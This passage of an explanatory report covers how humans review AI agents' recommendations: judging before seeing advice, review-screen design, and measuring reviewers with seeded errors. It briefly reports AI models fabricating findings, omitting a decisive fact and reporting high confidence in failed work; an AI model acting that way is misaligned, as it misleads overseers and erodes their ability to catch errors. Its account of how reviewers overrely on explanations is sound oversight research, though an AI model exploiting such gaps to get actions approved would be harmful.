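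With no recommendation to approve, the reviewer has to make a choice. But the model still selects the evidence and may leave out the fact that matters. Presenting both sides can also make a clear case look doubtful. Holmberg and colleagues argue for these designs but report no experiment of their own.

Studies of related designs provide a little evidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answers. Those questions accompanied an answer, so the research doesn't show what happens without one. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport, where one option should have been avoided. One of eight pilots without AI chose that airport without considering its traffic, compared with six of eight who received a recommendation for it. Among pilots who had support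 throughout the decision, four of eight made this mistake without a recommendation and three of eight made it with one. These groups are too small to show which kind of support is best.

### Judgement first in prostate pathology

Paige Prostate is a regulated product that uses judgement-first review. The software, which is not a language model, examines digital images of prostate tissue and marks the spot most likely to be cancer. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, authorised it in 2021. The agency's decision summary, republished by the medical software company Innolitics, describes the study behind the authorisation and how pathologists should use the product.

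In the study, 16 pathologists read 527 images without Paige and reread each one immediately afterwards with Paige's result. They entered their classifications (cancer, no cancer, or defer for more information) in an electronic form. The study compared the two readings of each image, so it required pathologists to record an unassisted classification.

In daily use, the pathologist must review the whole image and decide on a diagnosis before activating Paige. If the pathologist has not diagnosed cancer and Paige finds a suspicious area, the software prompts another look. The clearance documents that the FDA (2025) published for a rival product also describe pathologists activating Paige after they have reviewed and diagnosed the image. Pathologists must therefore decide first in both the study and daily use, but the documents describe recording that first result only for the study, and they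 describe no control that would stop a hurried pathologist from activating Paige early.

After pathologists saw Paige's result, the share of cancers they identified or deferred rose from 89.5% to 96.8%. The average pathologist initially classified 18 of the 171 cancer images as "no cancer" and then corrected about 13 of them. On average, each pathologist wrongly changed fewer than one image from "cancer" or "defer" to "no cancer". False alarms hardly changed.

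Pathologists accepted many useful corrections and seldom abandoned a correct finding, which is what should happen when reviewers make their own judgement first. But no group saw Paige's result first, so judging first may not be the reason. Pathologists might also have found some of the cancers on a second look without Paige. The FDA expected a substantially smaller benefit in practice, because a patient usually has a dozen or more samples and pathologists can order further tests.

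The rival product, Galen Second Read, makes the first judgement harder to skip because it reviews cases that a pathologist has already diagnosed as benign. It flags those that look suspicious. The benign diagnosis is the trigger rule, so the product can't catch a mistaken diagnosis of cancer.

### One invoice, reviewed both ways

In this invented example, a trigger rule calls an agent for every invoice above $20,000. The agent recommends paying a $48,000 invoice because it matches the order and the delivery note. But the invoice lists a new bank account that a fraudster supplied, and the agent does not mention the change.

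| Time | Advice first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The clerk sees "Pay", with the order and delivery note as evidence | The clerk sees the invoice, order, delivery note and supplier record, but no recommendation |
| 0:10 | The clerk checks that the amounts match | The clerk starts comparing the documents |
| 0:30 | The clerk presses Approve | The clerk is still comparing |
| 1:20 | | The clerk records "pay" or "hold" and the fact that decided it |
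| 1:25 | | The recommendation appears |
| 1:50 | | The clerk makes the final decision |

Suppose that clerks stop 10 of 100 such frauds when they see the advice first. If they make their own judgement first, the same 100 cases might end as follows.

| What the clerk does | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enters "pay" without reading | 10 | The money is gone, and the first answer was a token one |
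| Compares the documents but misses the new account | 40 | The money is gone, and the agent's agreement has made the clerk more confident |
| Records "hold", then gives way to the agent | 20 | The money is gone, but the log shows the change of mind |
| Records "hold" and phones the supplier | 30 | The clerk stops the fraud |

Having clerks record their own judgement first stops 20 more frauds in this example, but 70 still succeed. It can also delay good payments. A clerk who doesn't recognise a legitimate discount might record "hold" and stick to it even after the agent explains the discount correctly.

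The extra 80 seconds cost $1 if the clerk's time costs $45 an hour. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a 20-percentage-point rise in the catch rate saves an average of 0.001 × 0.2 × $48,000 = $9.60 per $48,000 invoice. The savings exceed the cost of the extra time when the average loss per fraudulent invoice is above $5,000, or somewhat more if false rejections also increase.

### When the extra effort is worthwhile

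Judgement-first review suits decisions that could cause large or irreversible losses, if the reviewer has time and can reach a view from the evidence without the model. Payments to new accounts and deletions of customer data are good candidates. A reviewer who can't do the task unaided will only guess, and may then anchor on that guess.

For urgent cases, an organisation can split the decision. The engineer could approve a low-risk restart at once and judge the cause of the fault the next morning, before reading the agent's diagnosis.

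Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they would improve the decision most. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a similar approach called "selective friction". The reviewer always sees the prediction, but a yellow flag appears when the system is uncertain. This approach relies on accurate uncertainty estimates, which is risky with language models that report high confidence in failed work. Fixed facts, such as a new payee or an action that can't be undone, are a safer basis for deciding when to require the reviewer to answer first.

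An organisation could also require reviewers to give their own answer first in a few randomly chosen routine cases. They would then keep practising the task, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and wouldn't learn to treat the requirement as a sign that something is wrong.

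## What to show on the review screen

Time to think helps only if the screen gives the reviewer something to check. In the invoice example, the clerk who judged first could notice the new bank account only because the screen showed the supplier record.

A complete review screen would show why the trigger rule fired, the data behind it, the recommendation and its sources, how uncertain the recommendation is, and the alternatives. It would also show what will change if the reviewer accepts, and how to undo it. But each item takes time to read, so the screen should include only those that help the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Researchers have tested the model's explanation more than any other item, and it often doesn't help reviewers make that distinction.

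### Why explanations often fail

People hoped that a bad explanation would expose a bad recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people recruited online. With help from an AI system, participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, 84% for the reviews and 65% for the LSAT, so that blindly following it would not give the best result.

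Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the supporting words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the answer and score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On all three tasks, the AI's help improved accuracy, but adding explanations made no measurable difference.

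On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there. Replacing the AI's highlights with ones chosen by a person did not significantly improve the results.

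A language model's explanations have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. Adding an explanation raised people's agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83% and made them feel more confident. It also raised their agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%.

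Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations alone often do not improve decisions. In one study they review, heat maps on mammograms helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists probably focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In another study, offering several types of explanation did not help people detect wrong advice.

### Making the check cheaper

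Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, they asked 731 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It explained its suggestion with a coloured line along its route, and the line crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

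The line did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50 squares). Written directions ("left, up, right") worked worse than the line and no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them square by square. In another version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

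A little algebra shows why. Suppose a share p of the recommendations is wrong, and avoiding a wrong one is worth B minutes of the reviewer's time. Accepting without checking then has an expected cost of p × B. Checking the explanation takes V minutes and doing the whole task alone takes S. If both methods reliably reveal an error, checking the explanation is the cheapest choice when

V < S and V < p × B

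The first condition, which Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise, is that checking must take less effort than doing the task alone. The second means that this effort must also be less than the expected loss from accepting the recommendation unchecked. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, avoiding a wrong one is worth 40 minutes, and diagnosing the fault alone takes 15 minutes. A check is then worth making only if it takes less than 2 minutes (5% of 40). If an explanation takes 12 minutes to check, that is quicker than working alone, but the reviewer will still accept the recommendation without looking. The reviewer would check a graph that takes 30 seconds. If the whole task took only one minute, the reviewer could do it unaided, and an explanation would help little.

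The second condition gets harder to meet as the agent improves, so a more reliable agent needs a screen that is quicker to check. If only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the check has to take less than 24 seconds. Raising B also helps, at least in maze tasks, where people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong explanation contained a visible impossibility, such as a path that crossed a wall. A wrong explanation of why a pump is failing contains no such visible error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely help because they don't let people verify the answer.

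Some written explanations do help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with AI advice. Explanations from a language model raised the rate at which people agreed with right advice from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the rate at which they recovered from wrong advice from 27.5% to 47.5%. The explanations may have worked because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. A recommendation to restart a service depends on facts outside its explanation, so the explanation is harder to check by reading.

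### Evidence that the agent did not write

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't tell what the agent left out or made up. At Penda, for example, a reviewer would have needed the patient's notes to see that the model had made up a finding about dehydration.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence of this kind with a model's explanation. Its 162 participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, and 30% of the facts were wrong. One group saw the full article, one saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked most relevant, and one saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the published averages.

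| Evidence | Time per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% |

People who saw the explanation were the fastest and accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as either of the other groups. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because the explanation group also accepted nearly all the right answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy while accepting most of the wrong answers.

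The researchers told the model to justify each answer, so an explanation that weighed the evidence instead might do less harm. They also excluded people who rarely opened the evidence, but a busy reviewer may not open it at all. The search program found the paragraphs by looking for words from the AI's answer, so it could miss a contradiction worded differently elsewhere.

For a rule-triggered agent, ordinary software can supply much of the evidence. It already has the rule, the threshold, the measured value and the time, so the screen can show why the rule fired without using the model. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose recording which signals triggered a review and which parts of the output they concern. They have not tested this with users, but it takes little work and lets a reviewer see whether the value crossed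 the threshold barely or by a wide margin.

The screen should then show the readings themselves. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating software-verified facts from the model's summary and marking evidence as current, stale or missing. It also warns against implying that verified facts make the recommendation right.

Combining readings into one score can discourage checking. Romeo and Conti describe a hiring study in which some people saw a single AI matching score for each candidate and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. People who saw the single score checked less, although their decisions were not measurably worse. A "pump health: 34%" figure might have the same effect. Showing forty sensor readings would be no better, because the reviewer would have to search for the two that matter.

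### Source links that nobody opens

Many systems link to sources so users can check an answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding three links to an answer without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations had not done.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews other research and also finds that few people inspect the evidence behind links.

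Explanations undid much of the benefit. With both links and an explanation, people agreed with 77% of wrong answers. They also agreed with 80% of right answers, up from 73% with links alone, so adding the explanation would improve overall accuracy unless more than about 43% of the answers were wrong. This supports keeping explanations where mistakes do little harm. The case is weaker at a review gate, where accepting one wrong action may do much more harm than rejecting several right ones. The study also used questions that most people got wrong unaided, whereas a reviewer should know the job.

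Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links. They expect that broken or irrelevant links would not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. Designers can avoid some of these problems by quoting the relevant line beside each claim and keeping the link for context. If the link leads to live data, the data may have changed since the agent read it, so the screen should show the value the agent used, with its timestamp, next to the latest value.

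### Showing uncertainty

Language models can express doubt in words. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered people's trust in the model and made their answers more accurate. Later results are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises tests in which a simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective. Marking the individual words a model was unsure of reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

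The LSAT study shows that a display can reduce over-reliance without improving decisions. When people saw the AI's probabilities instead of only its answer, they recovered from 35% of wrong advice, up from 27.5%. But they agreed with 55% of right advice, down from 62.5%, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. The probabilities seem to have made them more sceptical of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

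One problem with confidence scores is that they describe groups of cases. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People still couldn't tell which answers were wrong among those with the same score. If a reviewer sees ten recommendations marked 80%, two of them should be wrong, but the reviewer can't tell which two from the score. The score can help the reviewer decide where to look harder, provided that the screen also shows information to examine.

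The confidence score also has to be well calibrated, meaning that recommendations marked 90% turn out right 90% of the time. If only 70% of them do, a reviewer who believes the score will underestimate the risk of error by a factor of three. If avoiding an error is worth 40 minutes, the reviewer will spend at most 4 minutes on a check when up to 12 would be justified. An overconfident score can therefore do more harm than no score, because it gives people a reason to skip the check.

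Developers can correct a model's confidence scores using past cases whose right answers are known. If recommendations marked 90% were right 70% of the time, the screen should show 70%. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their review classifier's scores this way before showing them to anyone. The adjustment corrects the scores but doesn't improve their ranking, so it helps reviewers choose what to check only if the model already tends to give its mistakes lower scores. Bansal and colleagues' classifier made 8 errors in each set of 50 reviews, and 7 of those were in the less confident half. The programming agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave their successes barely higher scores than their failures. After adjustment, nearly all their work would carry the same low score, which would be accurate but wouldn't show a reviewer which work to check.

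A specific doubt, such as "Oil level not measured since Friday", gives the reviewer more to act on than a percentage does, because a person can go and measure the oil. Contradictions also give the reviewer something specific to check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, and these may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result supports having software highlight conflicts that a hurried reader would miss.

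### Showing an alternative

Showing only one recommendation makes the decision look like a yes-or-no choice. Bansal and colleagues tried also showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People then followed the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended. But their accuracy did not significantly improve, apparently because doubting the AI's answer was easier than finding the right one.

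Palod and colleagues tested a related design with a language model. Participants had finished high school and judged answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, most of which they could not solve themselves. Half the answers were wrong. Calculations from the published results show that people who saw only the answer accepted 53% of the wrong answers and 61% of the right ones. The figures were 58% and 75% for people who also saw an argument for the answer, and 47% and 68% for those who saw arguments for and against it. The two-sided version looks best, but with only 25 people in each group, the differences in accepting wrong answers could easily be chance. Showing the model's full reasoning gave the same overall accuracy as the two-sided version, 60%, because people accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones.

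An alternative may be more useful to a reviewer who knows the job than it was to these participants. An engineer who sees "faulty sensor" beside "overheating bearing" knows how to distinguish them. But the alternative should come with evidence, because without it the reviewer only has another plausible sentence to read.

### What will happen if the reviewer accepts

An approval request usually names an action, but the reviewer has to judge its result. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues designed a screen around the result. In their example, which involves sending a file to an auditor, the top of the screen quotes the user's restriction to summary totals. Below that, it shows the exact file, its history and the recipient. Directly above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The screen doesn't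 call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

The information on the review screen comes from a program that records what the agent does and which files it uses to create others. The program ignores the agent's own account of what it did. If the record is incomplete, the screen shows the gap instead of implying that the action is safe.

Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, each with 20 people. The last two contained the same facts in different arrangements.

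| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence was associated with a further reduction of about 8 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either arrangement, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

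A consequence statement can also be wrong. In a separate test, the recording program identified 107 of 120 violations, missed 7, and reported too little evidence for the other 6. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statement may approve a missed violation without opening the log. Nobody has yet tested how often reviewers catch a false statement on this screen.

The screen should also state how to reverse the action, what undoing it restores and can't restore, how long that takes and when the option expires. "You can undo this" is too vague. Hossain and colleagues did not test an undo option or the layout of the buttons.

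### One pump alarm on two screens

Suppose a waterworks uses an agent to respond to pump alarms. A rule triggers the agent when a bearing's temperature reading stays above 80 °C for five minutes. The rule fires for Pump 3, and the agent recommends stopping that pump and starting Pump 4. But the bearing is fine, and its temperature sensor is faulty.

The first screen shows a fluent paragraph above a large "Approve" button. According to the paragraph, Pump 3 has a sustained rise in bearing temperature, which is consistent with failing lubrication, and switching promptly to Pump 4 will prevent damage. From this screen, the operator can tell that the explanation makes sense.

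The second screen contains the following.

| Part of the screen | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Rule | Bearing above 80 °C for 5 minutes; fired at 02:14 |
| Readings at 02:16 | Sensor A: 87 °C. Sensor B, on the same bearing: 58 °C. Vibration and motor current: normal. Oil level: last measured 6 days ago |
| Recommendation | Stop Pump 3 and start Pump 4 |
| Disputed inference | "The bearing is overheating." Sensor A supports this; sensor B and the vibration reading do not |
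| Alternative | Sensor A is faulty. Keep Pump 3 running and measure the bearing by hand |
| Effect of accepting | Low water pressure in the north district for about 3 minutes; no spare pump until Pump 3 restarts |
| Undo | Restart Pump 3, which takes 10 minutes and lowers the pressure again |
| Choices | "Accept", "Change" and "Reject", all the same size |

The operator can find the problem in a few seconds by comparing the two sensors. This takes much less effort than diagnosing the pump from scratch, so it meets the condition from the maze studies. A fixed rule can flag any large difference between sensors on the same bearing, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention it.

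Experiments most strongly support showing the readings and the details of the action. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had source passages instead of a model's explanation, and fewer unsafe requests when they had the facts about the action. There is weaker evidence for stating the effect in one place and for highlighting the disputed inference. The support for highlighting is that people seemed to notice contradictions in explanations. The evidence for showing an alternative is weaker still.

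The other parts of the screen are reasonable, but none of these experiments tested whether it helps to show the rule, the age of each reading or how to undo an action. They didn't test equally sized buttons either, but a large "Approve" beside a small "Other options" makes it easier for the operator to approve before reading anything. "Change" lets the operator start Pump 4 without stopping Pump 3, or ask for a hand measurement first. "Reject" should pass the alarm to the on-call engineer.

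No one has tested the whole screen, and it takes longer to read than the agent's paragraph alone. An operator with forty alarms in a shift may start to skim it. The designer could put the rule, the two conflicting readings and the effect of accepting the recommendation at the top, and collapse the normal readings. The agent's paragraph could go at the bottom, so that the operator sees the sensors disagree before reading it.

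## Testing whether the review works

A waterworks that installs the pump screen still has to test whether its operators reject wrong recommendations. The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a high rate can come from a good agent or an inattentive reviewer. In this invented example, two review gates each handle 1,000 recommendations.

| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
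|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | 18 | 15 |
| Right ones the reviewer rejects | 2 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 2 | 135 |

The approval rate is more useful when the agent's error rate is known. The inattentive reviewer rejects only 20 recommendations, so even if every rejection were correct, 130 of the 150 errors would get through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this reasoning to the extreme case, arguing that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. A high rejection rate is also weak evidence of good review, since the rejected recommendations may have been right. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections.

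An organisation that doesn't measure its reviewers has to assume how good they are, and its plans may depend heavily on that assumption. When *READY or Not* lowered the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% for 496 deployment policies, the average share of cases that needed review rose by 23 percentage points, and 311 of the policies ended up sending every case to a person.

### Finding the errors that reviewers missed

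Calculating a catch rate or a false rejection rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. One way to find out is to review past cases again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests establishing the right answers with ample time and resources, then comparing them with what reviewers caught under their normal workload. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because people defer to colleagues as well as to machines.

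Suppose a reviewer approved 950 recommendations and rejected 50. Second reviewers examine all 50 rejections and a random 200 of the approvals. They agree with 20 of the rejections and find 6 wrong approvals, or 3% of that sample. If 3% of all 950 approvals were wrong, about 28 errors got through, so the first reviewer caught 20 of about 48 errors, a catch rate of roughly 41%. The false rejection rate is about 3%. Six errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 60%. The second reviewers will also miss some errors, which makes the first reviewer look better.

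Later outcomes can reveal errors that both reviewers missed, such as when a supplier complains that a payment never arrived. But these outcomes may take months to appear, and an organisation seldom learns what a rejected action would have done.

Time per case can expose only the worst reviewing. Four seconds is too short to read a ten-page contract, but a reviewer who took four minutes may not have been reading it either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when cases get more complex. Reviewers also get faster as they learn the job, so a fall in review time doesn't prove that reviewing has got worse, but it is a reason to measure the catch rate.

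Reviewers' opinions of their own reviewing are even weaker evidence. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians labeled medical terms in patients' notes for about eight hours each. When the software filled in some labels in advance, the clinicians accepted some improper ones and added fewer of their own, yet they thought they were being thorough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result for 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed those defects.

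### Writing seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong recommendation that an organisation places among real ones. Seeded errors measure the catch rate directly if they resemble the agent's real mistakes, so the best ones are based on errors the agent has already made. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted plausible mistakes in financial briefs, such as a figure from an old period, a figure from another company or two transposed digits. For the invoice agent, a seeded error might be a recommendation to pay a bank account that differs from the one in the supplier's record.

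Some of the errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. The experiment tested only AI systems, but people may also miss omissions, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

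The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type of error, and spread them over several copies of a paper so that no copy contained an unrealistic number. The researchers also included clean copies to count false alarms. They warn that "subtle" may mean something different for a citation than for an equation, so an organisation should report the catch rate for each type of error as well as the overall rate.

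Before a seeded error goes into a test, someone who knows the job should confirm that it is an error and that reviewers can detect it from the evidence on the screen. In *Counting the Bandages*, an unusual space in three companies' names made it impossible to look up their figures. A similar fault in a test of a review gate would count against reviewers who had no way to find the error.

### How many to use

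If reviewers catch 30 of 60 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 62%. The interval shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved the result. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard method, and assume that reviewers catch half of the errors.

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 19% to 81% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
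| 60 | 30 | 38% to 62% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

Sixty seeded errors are enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 15%, but too few to rank ten reviewers who saw six each or to reliably detect a moderate decline. An organisation needs about 170 seeded errors before a change and 170 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%. These calculations treat each error as independent. If all 60 are versions of the same mistake, the result mostly shows whether reviewers know about that mistake.

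A review gate that handles 1,000 recommendations a week can reach 60 seeded cases in six weeks at a seeding rate of 1%. A gate that handles 20 a week would need more than a year, even at 5%. A separate exercise with invented cases may be more practical there, although reviewers will know it is a test.

### Keeping the test safe and fair

A seeded error must not take effect when a reviewer approves it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends blocking test actions before they have any consequence. The program that carries out approved actions should keep a list of seeded errors and refuse to run any action on it. The list must not appear on the review screen. The organisation should first test the block with a harmless action, and should keep seeded cases out of any records it uses to train or evaluate the agent.

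A clerk who spots a false bank account may phone the supplier or call the police, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the clerk rejects the payment. If the seeded error replaced a real recommendation, the software has to return the real one to the queue. Seeding errors during an emergency is also unwise, because a false recommendation could delay a repair.

The organisation should tell reviewers that it seeds errors and what it will do with the results, but not which cases contain the errors. Reviewers will find out anyway the first time they catch a seeded error. Telling them may change their behaviour. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites research suggesting that people who know they are being watched tend to shift their threshold to avoid mistakes. Seeding errors permanently at a low rate reduces this problem, because reviewers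 always work under the conditions that the organisation tests.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees. They propose using a missed error to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. This gives reviewers less reason to game the test than using missed errors to decide their pay.

### How seeding changes attention

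Seeding makes errors more common, and people search differently when they expect to find something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half the images contained a target against searches in which few did, most often 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals shifted in the same way as novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average.

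A catch rate measured with many seeded errors will therefore probably be higher than the rate without them. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common the targets were. If that holds for small differences, seeding 1% of cases should barely distort the measurement, but it will also do little to improve reviewers' attention.

More seeding might help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to make people find more rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

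Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. A "correct" message after each routine approval could therefore make reviewers less alert, but they should still be told about the seeded errors they missed. All this research is on searching images, and reading a written recommendation may differ.

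### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real luggage. Many countries require this practice, which is called threat image projection. The security officer gets feedback on each projected image. At many airports, EU rules require officers who find too few of them to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

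In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that officers at one European airport detected, on average, 88% of the threats that software projected into X-ray images. They then had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the software projected the object onto loose items in a tray, and 8% when it used a bag. Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats the officers would find.

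The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who find more projected threats also do better in certification tests. But a good score in one test doesn't guarantee a good score in another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets.

The US experience shows that an organisation also has to check the test itself. *Aviation Security*, a report by the federal auditor GAO, found that airports had not submitted complete results from projected threats in any year from 2009 to 2014. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, also ran programmes that tested them by sending people through with prohibited items. In 2015 it concluded that earlier results from one of these programmes were unreliable and probably too favourable, and hired a contractor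 to run independent tests. In 2017 the TSA reported that projected threats help officers stay vigilant but are little help in deciding how to train them, because the software inserts the threats at random.

### Separating skill from caution

A reviewer can catch every seeded error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones from the willingness to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas, which in the terms of a review gate are

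d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, while a higher criterion means the reviewer needs more evidence before rejecting one.

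| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Reviewer B | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Reviewer B stops more errors but, by this measure, is worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If A were willing to reject 30% of right recommendations, as B does, A should catch about 87% of the wrong ones.

The formulas can also help evaluate a new screen or training course. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that accuracy can change because reviewers get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or because they become more suspicious. If the catch rate and the false rejection rate both rise after a course while d′ stays the same, the course has only made reviewers more suspicious. When a reviewer catches all or none of the seeded errors, z is infinite, so the usual correction is to add half an error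 to the number caught and one to the total.

However, d′ assumes that wrong recommendations vary as much in how suspicious they look as right ones do. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for luggage. When they told 31 officers to reject more readily, d′ fell, although the instruction should not have affected the officers' skill. They recommend also calculating

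dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false rejection rate)]

with s at 0.5, which allows for threats that vary more than harmless bags do. With that value, A scores 1.04 and B scores 1.40, so B is now the better judge. The order changes at an s of about 0.75. Nobody has established the right value for reviewing an agent's recommendations, though wrong ones probably do vary widely, from absurd to almost undetectable. An organisation can estimate s by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision. And if A and B each saw only 60 seeded errors, the difference in d′ could easily be chance.

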